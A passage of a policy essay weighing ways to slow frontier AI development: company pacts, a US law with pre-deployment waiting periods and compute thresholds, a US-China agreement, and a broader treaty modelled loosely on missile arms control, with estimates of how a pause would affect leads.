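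Critics also think the leaders want to keep their lead. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) accepts that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous but objects to self-regulation by the company that is winning. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Accenture may hesitate to report a breach when it has that much money to lose.

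A pact works only if its members gain from restraint, so a selfish motive would not by itself make it fail. The motive becomes a problem when the pact hurts trailing companies more than leaders. A company about to overtake a leader would lose more from a pause than the simple example assumes, so it would have a good reason to stay out.

**American regulation.** A law could bind companies that don't want to join, which is why Amodei prefers it. It would also avoid most of the competition-law problem, because the companies would be obeying Congress rather than making a deal with each other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlines a law with risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a waiting period before a new model can help build the next one. Freedom Bunker reports that he proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days and notes that this is a large share of any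 American company's lead. However, a wait that applied to all of them would hardly change their order.

How much restraint would reduce the lead over China depends on how much AI contributes to research. Freedom Bunker reports that METR, an independent evaluator, found Anthropic improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the speedup to AI. If so, that added help accounts for roughly 40 per cent of the present pace, and losing it completely for 90 days would set progress back 36 days. If that happened with each of three frontier models a year, the annual loss would be about three and a half months, and a seven-month lead would last about two years.

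That is close to a worst case at present, because older models could still help during the wait and Chinese developers might slow down too. The loss would be larger if AI did more of the research. The 40 per cent figure is uncertain because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

Regulators also have to decide which companies to cover. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* reports David Sacks's claim that Anthropic is lobbying for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations of training computation, while frontier models use about 10²⁷. That hundredfold difference is about 3.3 years of growth at the frontier's usual fourfold a year. A law meant to stop anyone overtaking a paused leader wouldn't need so low a threshold, but one meant to keep dangerous models from spreading might, because more efficient training reduces the computation needed to build them.

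The immediate obstacle is political. President Trump rejected the September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, worries about officials who could stop a company's AI, and says Amodei has not explained how to keep them honest.

**The United States and China.** If both governments could bind their companies, the closest outsider would be well over a year behind. Neither country would have to fear being overtaken by the other, and that fear is Amodei's main reason for calling a pause infeasible. Zvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has not said clearly whether he would support an indefinite pause if China joined. His answer would show whether his position depends on China or he would oppose a pause anyway. He also cites the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely as reasons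 to continue.

China has less reason than the United States to sign a treaty for a joint slowdown. The Brussels Times argues that a slowdown would freeze the race while the Americans were ahead, just as China was beginning to benefit from its growing electricity supply. An offer might be more attractive if it included chips or safety methods that China would otherwise lack, but American policy is to limit China's access to chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reports that the campaign group Pause AI thinks China should still want a treaty that reliably made other countries stop.

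Before Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two governments to discuss the speed of AI development, though it did not expect a treaty. The summit produced a line for reporting AI incidents and a promise to meet again in China within two months, but no agreement to slow down. At the end of November, Amodei welcomed the two governments' progress but mentioned only the incident line and the encouragement of further cooperation.

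**A wide treaty.** An agreement between two countries leaves out others who may matter later. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic suggested arms control on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the main treaty on those missiles in 1987. The United States left it in 2019, accusing Russia of violations, and American officials also complained that China had been free to build such missiles.

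AI could create new outsiders more quickly. At the rates in the previous section, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget could match the leader's present model after roughly two to three and a half years. It would take longer if a pause also slowed the invention of better methods. Even so, a treaty that lasted several years would have to cover developers that nobody now counts as competitors, and inspectors would have to find them. Such a treaty would also give Europe and other excluded countries a formal part in the decisions, but negotiations would be slower and more governments could refuse.
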